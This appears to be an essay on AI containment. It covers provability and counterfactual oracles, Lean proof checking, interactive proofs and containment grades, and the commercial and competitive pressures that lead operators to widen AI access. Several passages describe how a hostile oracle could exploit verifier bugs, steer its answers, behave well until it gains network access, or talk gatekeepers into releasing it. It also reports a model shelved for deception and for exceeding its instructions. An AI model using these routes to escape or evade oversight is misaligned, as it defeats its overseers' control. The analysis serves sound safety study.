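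The capability behind the proofs could also add to the danger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann result, which was that the methods should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the progress that makes a provability oracle worth having also leaves less time to use it.

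### Asking for the right theorem

Even a correct 0 or 1 can mislead people who have asked for the wrong theorem. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A short piece of Lean code appears to state the same theorem, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement in the code is false. An oracle asked to prove it would return 0 every time, and the operators might suspect the AI of withholding a proof. If the statement were instead too easy, the oracle would return 1, and people would mistake this for proof of a deeper theorem.

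An expert would spot the zero at once, but other statements are far longer. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

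*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) criticises a related practice, in which an AI translates a written proof into Lean and people take a successful check as confirmation of the written proof. The paper argues that the translation can change the meaning, and that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. This is a strong objection to trusting the written proof, but it matters little for Alice's design, where people never see the proof and need only the statement to be right.

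The verifier can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did a slightly outdated version of an independent checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited a different bug in each. A bug of this kind would let a hostile AI choose the bit again.

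Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. Lean now ships with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that con-leche could still fail if the software used to build it has bugs. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof of consistency under Joachim Breitner's supervision, so people now check AI-written proofs with an AI-written checker. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says the fear that AI agents would exploit such bugs unprompted is theoretical, since he had seen no agent try it. That is reassuring about current agents, but Alice designed her oracle for an AI that would try to exploit such bugs.

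### Letting the AI suggest the theorem

Since choosing theorems is most of the work, Alice finally asks whether the AI could suggest some. It might outline a framework for building safe AI for researchers and prove things about it. Bob says this would make him very worried. The AI could build a deadly flaw into the framework, such as a weakness to blackmail or to *Pascal's mugging*, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates every decision. A verifier could miss the flaw even if all the theorems were true and their proofs valid, because it checks only whether a theorem follows from the axioms, not why the AI picked it.

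If operators let the AI write its own definitions because stating the theorem by hand is tedious, they replace a one-bit channel with a much wider one. At 40 characters a line, 10,000 lines of definitions amount to 3.2 million bits of ordinary computer text, about the length of a novel.

The AI systems that produced the results of 2026 had this freedom because nobody had confined them to a proof channel. Alpöge describes an open collaboration in which he steered the work towards combining two ideas, and Claude then made suggestions that left him in awe. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write, check and prove all the intermediate statements. People fixed the goal as Alice would have wished, but they could read everything else the agents wrote.

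In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found another result about the zeta function while trying. Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper. A provability oracle would have returned only 0, and nobody would have learned of the other result. This supports Bob's view that much of the value lies in the choice of theorem. It also means that AI's mathematical results in 2026 are not evidence that a boxed AI would be equally productive.

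### Longer answers without more freedom

Some proposals try to recover usefulness by allowing long answers whose content the AI cannot choose. One would release an answer only if a checker confirms that it is the single valid one, and always after exactly an hour. If the laboratory asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, listed in order of size, the answer may be hundreds of digits long. Only one list is correct, so the AI can either supply it or stay silent.

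Few questions have a unique answer that a computer can check. A commenter on this proposal objected that people want general AI for problems with some ambiguity. A specialised program might be enough for a well-defined puzzle.

A more ambitious proposal uses *interactive proofs*, in which an untrusted prover convinces a verifier through a series of questions and answers. Suppose an AI says that two alloy samples differ, and an engineer cannot see any difference. The engineer secretly tosses a coin to decide which sample to show, and asks the AI which one it is. If the samples were identical, the AI could only guess. It would get twenty such tests right with a probability of:

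$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

After twenty correct answers the engineer can be nearly certain that the samples differ, without having heard a word about how.

The secret coin makes the verifier much more powerful. With ordinary written proofs, a fast verifier can confirm "yes" answers to problems in the class NP, because each has a short proof. If the verifier can also interact with the prover and use private randomness, it can confirm answers to every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that took. This larger class, PSPACE, includes many questions of the form "does no solution exist?"

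That repairs a weakness in Christiano's genie scheme, where one genie could withhold the harmless proof 0110 to lead the search to the dangerous 1011. Under the new rules, the search moves on from proofs beginning with 0 only after the AI has proved that none exists. Because 0110 exists, the AI could pass that test only by extraordinary luck. If it refuses to cooperate, the search stops. Operators could therefore extract a complete design, such as the first in alphabetical order among the shortest that meet their specification, without the AI influencing which design they get.

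The AI can still steer by refusing to answer, just as it can by falsely answering "undetermined", and the proposal's author considered this a potentially fatal obstacle. Operators could commit in advance to a sequence of questions, or stop using an AI that fails on problems that seem easy for it. Both remedies require operators to know a good deal about problems they have not solved. Nobody knows how much extra computing the prover would need.

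The larger difficulty is that most of what people want from an AI has no mathematical definition. An interactive oracle could find proofs, design circuits to a specification, discover flaws in software and break ciphers. Software flaws and broken ciphers would be dangerous in the wrong hands, even though the AI had not chosen the answers. Nobody has written a specification for molecular machines, though one might be possible because chemistry follows mathematical laws, and a specification for "a safe AI" is even further off.

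### Questions that suit the restricted designs

The Low-bandwidth and Counterfactual Oracles can take questions that nobody could state as theorems, but they too lose much of an oracle's usefulness. Armstrong warned entrants to *Contest* that operators could no longer ask whatever they liked or hold long discussions to clarify their terms. The Counterfactual Oracle's answers might not even mean anything to the operators, because those answers describe a world in which nobody read them.

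A good question for either design has an outcome that somebody can score by the end of the episode. Choosing which safety team to fund suits the Low-bandwidth Oracle, but operators can also put the question to the Counterfactual Oracle indirectly. They promise that if an erasure prevents them from seeing the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. They then ask which team would most consistently beat the others.

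Wei Dai won the prize for the best Counterfactual Oracle question. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions had the Oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Dai's entries asked the Oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If the prediction was erased before anyone read it, the Oracle was rewarded for how similar it was to the posts people then wrote. If the period is a year, researchers get a year's ideas at once, but these are roughly the ideas they would have written anyway, which makes the answers safer and also limits how good they can be.

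Another entry tried to get past this limit by letting a person consult the Oracle while working. If $M(Q)$ is the Oracle's hidden answer to question $Q$, and $H(Q \mid M)$ is the answer of a person who may ask the Oracle other questions, the Oracle loses reward according to the distance $d$ between them:

$$\text{loss} = d\big(H(Q \mid M),\, M(Q)\big)$$

The Oracle learns to match the answers of a person with an assistant, and the assistant improves as the Oracle does. Dai wondered whether the Oracle might then design its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. The reply was that the Oracle is rewarded for each answer only on the question it addresses, and that an Oracle that cared about more than the current question would cause trouble under any scheme.

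Dai also proposed asking the Oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. This was the most useful question, but it would undo the restriction, because the committee could recommend further questions as well as actions. The Oracle and the committee together would then amount to a superintelligent agent.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the loss of usefulness as a practical constraint and sorts containment measures by how much they burden the researchers who use them.

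| Grade | Meant for | Examples | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Teams that do not expect human-level AI yet | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines | Little: setup and use stay simple |
| Medium | Teams that may have human-level AI | Live outside supervision, special hardware, no memory of the researchers between runs | Modest: the same order of magnitude as working without it |
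| Heavy | Superintelligent AI | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, encrypted computation, a very remote data centre | Severe: much slower work and very little output |

A heavy measure such as shuffling can greatly reduce how much the AI can communicate. Ten yes-or-no answers in a known order can convey any of 1,024 messages. If the AI cannot control the order, it can choose only how many of the ten are "yes", so only 11 messages are possible. Encryption slows the AI down. Even the hundredfold slowdown that Christiano hoped for is well outside the medium grade.

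Alice's oracle is a heavy precaution, whereas the precautions around AI-written proofs in 2026 were mostly light. Xena's author compiled the Fermat code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. Lean's new checking command also runs in a sandbox unless the user turns it off. Both sandboxes protect the computer that checks the proof but don't limit the AI that wrote it.

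Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence, and expected heavy containment to be infeasible for a team with competitors. They also worried about systems that are secure but limited in use. A researcher who ran into a limit might disable something essential to get around it, perhaps only because the container did not work with a standard software library or took too long to configure.

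## Why operators decide to widen access, and what holds them back

The director of the materials laboratory can change the rules that a researcher would break by disabling a safeguard. The director could connect the oracle to the network, let it answer in prose, or sell its answers to outside customers, all without the oracle doing anything to bring this about. Such decisions *widen access*, meaning that they give a system more output, tools, users or permissions than the original restriction allowed.

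Suppose that widening access would bring the operators a gain $G$ but could also lead to a disaster. If they weigh only their own interests, they will go ahead when:

$$G > \hat{p}\,D$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the operators' own estimate of the probability of a disaster, and $D$ is the part of the damage they would suffer themselves. The true probability may be much higher, and most of the damage may fall on other people.

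### Reasons for letting a system out

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* gives four reasons why people might release an AI they had successfully contained: they want profit or fear their competitors, they think confinement is wrong, they trust the system, or they are desperate. His later post *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* adds criminal and terrorist reasons. These matter mainly for stolen or downloaded copies, because somebody who wants to do harm has little reason to confine the AI first.

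Profit increases $G$. Sotala argues that businesses have always automated whatever they could, and that a company run by people may lose to one run by a capable AI. Fear of accidents does not always stop them. Trading firms trust algorithms with enormous sums despite the risk of software faults like the one that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Knight lost its own money, and operators have even less reason to hold back when outsiders would suffer most of the damage.

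Sotala expected large, established companies to be more cautious than startups, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose releasing a system would earn a company \$10 million but has a 1% chance of causing \$5 billion of damage, which the company would have to pay for. The expected damage is \$50 million, so a company worth \$100 billion would refuse. A startup worth \$20 million would accept, because it can't lose more than it is worth and its expected loss is therefore only \$200,000.

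The established companies moved towards agents anyway. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents at its own, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The page attributes the shift to user demand and investor excitement. The companies may have thought a disaster very unlikely, or expected to bear little of the harm.

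Ethical objections to confinement have had less visible influence. Sotala cites the philosopher David Gunkel, who asked whether machines might have moral rights, and suggests that designers might come to see an AI as somewhat like their child. But a director who thought the oracle was suffering could shut it down or change how the laboratory treats it, without connecting it to a network. Ethical objections are more worrying when many people have access, since any one of them could act alone to release the oracle.

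Operators' confidence in a system lowers $\hat{p}$. That confidence can rest on the belief that the system is too weak to do harm or that its values are good, and the two beliefs need different evidence. Tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to draw it out. A good record is even weaker evidence about values, because an oracle that is waiting for a better opportunity gives the same answers as a harmless one. Engineers who start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the oracle is waiting should still think so after ten thousand correct answers. Those answers show that the oracle is competent, which the engineers may easily mistake for evidence that it is safe.

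Desperate operators have little left to lose, which makes $D$ small. Sotala takes this case from James Miller, who pointed out that people close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally free even a dangerous AI. Suppose a hostile AI would kill everyone, and a government at war expects a 5% chance of survival, or 20% if it releases its AI. Releasing the AI raises the government's chance by 15 percentage points, but might reduce an otherwise safe neutral country's chance from nearly 100% to 20%. Nobody has yet faced this choice, but a laboratory that expects a reckless rival to release a dangerous system first could reason similarly.

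### What a race rewards

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that a race between developers rewards those who skimp on precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the idea into a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Team $i$ has a capability $c_i$ and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

$$c_i - s_i$$

finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s_i$.

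If two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 both take every precaution, they score $-0.2$ and $-0.4$, and the stronger team wins safely. But the weaker team could cut its safety to 0.7, score $-0.1$ and win, with a 30% chance of disaster. If each team thinks a victory for the other is as bad as a disaster, the weaker team will drop its precautions altogether and score 0.6. To stay ahead, the stronger team then has to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, the gap between their capabilities, so the chance of disaster is about 80%.

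For an oracle, a high $s$ would include limiting engineers to twenty yes-or-no questions even when a rival's engineers can read a paragraph. In the model, teams may also become less safe if they know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to give up. The model's assumptions are harsh, and teams would keep more of their precautions if they disliked each other less or if their customers avoided unreliable products.

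OpenAI has allowed for competitive pressure in its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported a new line under which the company might "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews quotes the line more fully, including a promise of rigorous checks before any such change. The clause is defensible because one company prevents little harm by withholding an ability that anyone can already get from its competitor. But if every developer adopted such a clause, one developer's careless release would allow all the others to relax their rules.

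### Whether advice can stay separate from action

Competition would be less dangerous if people could get the full benefit of a capable AI from its advice alone. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that they could. He described an agent as a program that works out which action would best achieve some result and then carries it out. A *tool*, in his description, makes the same calculation but shows it to a person in an easily understood form, along with the alternatives.

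Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to see another. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool from a boxed oracle that wants to get out, because a tool wants nothing and so is not trapped. He thought people should assume by default that general AI would work like such a tool.

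*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, tests the idea on an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one that kills all humans and one that cures all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a person who read both would reject it. However, the person may see only a summary of each plan. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, credits Armstrong with the observation that a summary might leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. This could happen even if the tool had no hostile motive. Any readable summary of a plan with ten thousand steps has to omit nearly all of them, and the tool may be unable to identify the ones the reader would object to.

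Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting are separable steps, so a programmer can leave out the second. But programmers may not want to, and a wrapper can put it back in fifty lines of code. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* reports that Yudkowsky replied at the time that it was not obvious that developers would or should build general AI as a tool. Gwern went further and expected agents to displace tools, because agents are worth more commercially and because a system that can act also learns and reasons better.

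### The ten-minute task

The commercial argument is partly about speed. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, of which the system needs one and people need nine to read its advice, check it and carry it out. If the system becomes $k$ times faster, the task takes:

$$T = \frac{1}{k} + 9$$

$T$ never falls below nine minutes, however large $k$ becomes, so a faster system can save at most 10% of the time. Computer engineers call this limit *Amdahl's law*. The operators would save far more time by removing the people, and they would gain more from doing so as the system improved.

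| Speed of the system | Time with people | Time without people | Speed-up from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 times |
| 10 times faster | 9.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 91 times |
| 100 times faster | 9.01 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 901 times |

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, a firm that keeps the overseer can at most double its speed. Armies face the same problem. Sotala describes missile defence systems whose operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala also cites Wallach and Allen on the US military's aim to move people from "in the loop", where they must approve an action, to "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene.

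Checking also has a value, which the table leaves out. If a check catches a mistake with probability $c$, an uncaught mistake costs $L$, and the check itself costs $h$, it is worth keeping as long as:

$$cL > h$$

Suppose an engineer spends nine minutes checking each task, at a cost of \$15, and catches a mistake once in a thousand tasks. If each mistake would have cost \$100,000, the check saves an average of \$100 per task, and the laboratory should keep it. If a better oracle makes a mistake only once in ten thousand tasks, the check saves \$10, which is less than it costs. Dropping it may well be right for ordinary mistakes. But the laboratory estimates $c$ from mistakes it has already seen, so the estimate doesn't account for what an oracle might do if it is waiting for a better opportunity.

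In some fields, human checks eventually stop helping altogether. Gwern says that grandmasters playing in teams with chess programs at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings. Where mistakes do little harm and a program is better than its supervisors, the commercial argument for removing their checks is very hard to resist. The argument is much weaker in a nuclear power station, where an hour's delay is minor compared with an accident. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the removal of checks, but expects the pressure to remove them to persist.

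### Whether acting improves thinking

To illustrate the other argument, suppose the laboratory has 1,023 alloy samples ordered by nickel content and knows that they stop cracking above some level. An engineer who had to choose every test in advance might test every sample. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, discard half of the remaining samples each time, and find the level in ten tests.

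Gwern gives many examples in which an algorithm learns faster because it can choose what to look at next. He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, which makes it a tool, so it can match any tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, so a system that does slightly better but occasionally causes a catastrophe still ranks higher.

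The engineer could run the ten tests by hand, though, following the oracle's advice about which sample to try next. This would take longer but yield the same information, so direct access would only save time. Many of Gwern's other examples happen inside the computation, such as neural networks concentrating on the most relevant parts of their input or choosing how long to work on a problem. An oracle could do all of this without a network connection. The argument therefore supports Yudkowsky's point that a capable oracle has to steer its own thinking, but it gives a reason to connect the oracle to the network only where outside information would improve its answers.

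Customers who want a system that can act do not necessarily want one with lasting goals. Someone who wants a meeting room booked or a program repaired is asking for a task that ends. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent, an abstraction that researchers first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. Commercial pressure explains why operators would give a system a browser, but access to a browser does not by itself give the system a goal that extends beyond the current episode.

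Karnofsky's default picture fitted the first version of ChatGPT quite well, but it poorly describes the leading products of 2026. Their developers made most of the changes deliberately.

### From reading the web to acting on it

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI described one of the first steps toward wider access. They trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages to support its answers. In 56% of comparisons, evaluators preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task, so the access made the system more useful.

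Nakano and colleagues also noted that a browsing model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If the model stumbled on this trick, training might reinforce it. They thought the risk very low for WebGPT, because it could not submit forms and was far too weak to gain further privileges. As models became more capable, they argued, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, even during training, though they did not specify how much proof would be enough.

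ChatGPT had no web access when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. In March 2023 the company announced plugins, including a browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, a limit OpenAI said was partly for safety. It also announced plugins from other companies, and gave booking a flight and ordering food as examples of what these might do. OpenAI switched the browser off that summer because it sometimes displayed web content in ways the company had not intended, and restored it in September.

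In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicked buttons and filled in forms on ordinary websites. It asked users to confirm important actions and to type in passwords themselves. Just over three years after *WebGPT*, the company had removed the limit that Nakano and colleagues had relied on, for a much more capable model. In the same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. By June 2026 a product manager at Anthropic was suggesting that customers let a model work on long projects overnight.

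Each of these steps had an obvious benefit, and most came with a new safeguard. WebGPT could not use forms, while Operator could but asked for confirmation. An agent that runs overnight may have nobody awake to confirm its actions. Developers tested later models more thoroughly than WebGPT, so the burden of proof may have risen as Nakano and colleagues wanted, but without a stated standard, nobody can say whether it rose as fast as the models' abilities.

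### Restricting Mythos, then releasing it

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave the model to eleven large partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it said it eventually wanted people to use models of that class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

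The number of organisations with access later grew to several hundred, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* screened for requests about hacking, biology or copying the model's abilities, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. The existing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed.

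Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed that the company went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, the product manager who recommended overnight projects, attributed this to greater confidence in the safeguards. It also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Two of Sotala's reasons, profit and confidence, therefore favored the same decision, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

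Anthropic had some evidence for its confidence. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The company also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests. In terms of the inequality, it gave up some of $G$ to reduce $\hat{p}$, as a careful operator would. But the same company chose the condition, judged that it had met it, and stood to gain from deciding that it had.

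Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using both new models, after learning that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models.

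### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

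OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. So its main selling point was the independence that Gwern thought the market would reward, and OpenAI cancelled it because it took that independence too far. The cancellation is good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always outweigh safety concerns.

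It is weaker evidence that a company would give up a great deal for safety. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it lost only an upgrade, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. Its agents had recently hacked other organisations. According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had also warned AI companies to expect action from the Senate if they did not slow down, and OpenAI announced a slower pace of development little more than a week later. An operator without a good earlier model, or under less scrutiny, might decide differently.

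A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios said many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

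Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, which was the main concern about Mythos. It offers much less protection against a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. An internal model may work on the company's own code, help to train its successor, and run on more computing power than any customer could buy. In the materials laboratory, this would be like refusing to sell the oracle's answers while letting it rewrite the software that controls the lamps. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Jain had similarly said of GPT-6.1 that development should be safe whether or not OpenAI ships the model.

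### What could bind the operators

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an oracle's operators publish their questions in advance and put them to a vote. This would make it harder for a few people to use the oracle for their own benefit, and give others time to notice that a question is dangerous. If the materials laboratory had to do this, its director could not quietly ask how to ruin a competitor. But voters may not understand a technical question, and some questions are dangerous to publish. The vote also has to cover changes to the rules, since otherwise the director could follow the procedure for every yes-or-no question and then let the oracle answer in prose without asking anyone. Voting on each question would be impossible for a commercial model that answers millions a day, so a vote on what access the model has would be more practical.

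Companies have mostly bound themselves with written policies instead. Such a policy helps employees object when a manager wants to cut corners, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it. After its agents' attacks in 2026, OpenAI called its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's revision made the rules stricter, but the clause about competitors would let the company loosen them.

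Law can make such policies harder to abandon. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still weaken the framework, but they must publicly give their reasons for any significant change.

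Outside evaluators can check whether a company is following its rules. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. In June the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's word that its safeguards for Fable 5 were good enough. These evaluators could have told the public whether they were. But evaluators can't stop a release, so someone else has to act on their reports.

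The European Commission has had that power since August 2, 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, a company might risk the fine to release a popular model a month early. Losing the European market would cost far more. Both threats are weaker against internal use, because a company that keeps a model to itself has nothing to withdraw from the market. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models.

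The American order of June 2026 was faster than any of these procedures, shutting down two models worldwide within a day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to advanced AI. Governments can evidently bind an operator who has already widened access. But the order used a law about foreigners to address a concern about safeguards, and it applied to one company's models while rivals with some of the same abilities stayed on sale. Anthropic responded by calling for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

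In the race model, companies have a selfish reason to want common rules, since each can take more precautions if its rivals must do the same. OpenAI has promised to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would apply to internal access, which the other measures mostly don't cover.

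Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and Anthropic would gain if the rules kept new competitors out. How far it applies depends on who has to comply. A waiting period that covered only the most capable models would mainly delay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while requiring every developer to get a licence would protect them.

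A national law would also not bind foreign rivals. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed models, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most of the lead. The exceptions would be if American laboratories' unreleased models are further ahead or if Chinese developers agree to wait too.

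## How trust, persuasion and habit weaken the restrictions

A director may knowingly decide to connect the oracle to the network, but restrictions can also loosen without anyone making such a decision. Engineers may ask for slightly longer answers because the short ones have always been right, an assistant may stop reading the requests that need approval, or the laboratory may do whatever the oracle recommends. The oracle's answers can contribute to all of this even if it has no plan to escape.

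### What a clean record shows

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed loosening restrictions cautiously, in stages. His confinement protocol starts with the tightest channel and relaxes it after a period without trouble. In *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only that the protocol will give researchers a little more time.

*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022) builds on his work. In its approach, researchers begin with automated tests that return a single percentage, and they move on to more informative tests only after the system passes. They choose tests by comparing how much they learn from each bit with the risk that it helps the system manipulate whoever reads it. By this measure, a percentage is much better than having a researcher read every output. Adding another safety researcher can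 therefore make things worse when the system is very capable, because the system then has one more person to influence.

Even 1,000 uses without an incident show with 95% confidence only that the risk per use, $p$, is below about 0.3%. That limit is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{1000}$$

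The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly $-3$. After $n$ clean uses, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$.

A clean record is good evidence about later uses only if they resemble earlier ones. A thousand yes-or-no answers are very poor evidence about what the oracle will do when it can write a paragraph. The laboratory therefore has to restart its count of clean uses at zero whenever it widens the channel. If it widens the channel four times and waits for 1,000 clean uses each time, it will still know only that the failure rate on the current channel is below about 0.3%.

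The inference fails completely for an oracle that behaves well until it has more access. Suppose the engineers plan five stages, the last of which connects the oracle to the network, and think there is a 10% chance that it is hostile. If a hostile oracle were equally likely to reveal itself at any of the five stages, four quiet stages would reduce that chance to:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

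If a hostile oracle always waits for the network connection, four quiet stages leave the chance at 10%.

Staging is still worthwhile because it catches clumsy or impatient systems while they can do little damage. But it provides the least evidence about the last stage, where a failure would matter most. The engineers could try to provoke a failure earlier by giving the oracle a tempting chance to break the rules, such as access to extra computing power. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers such traps useful during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligent oracle, which would recognise them.

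Checking a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them, doesn't have this weakness. A laboratory that checks a tenth of the answers will probably catch an oracle that lies often, but has only a one in ten chance of catching a single decisive lie. It should therefore check every answer it will use for something irreversible, and a random sample of the rest.

### The AI-box experiments

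Even engineers who aren't swayed by an oracle's clean record might let it out if it talks them into it. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 by playing a boxed AI in private text chats. Nathan Russell, the gatekeeper in March, would have received \$10 for keeping the AI in, and David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in July, would have received \$20, but both let it out.

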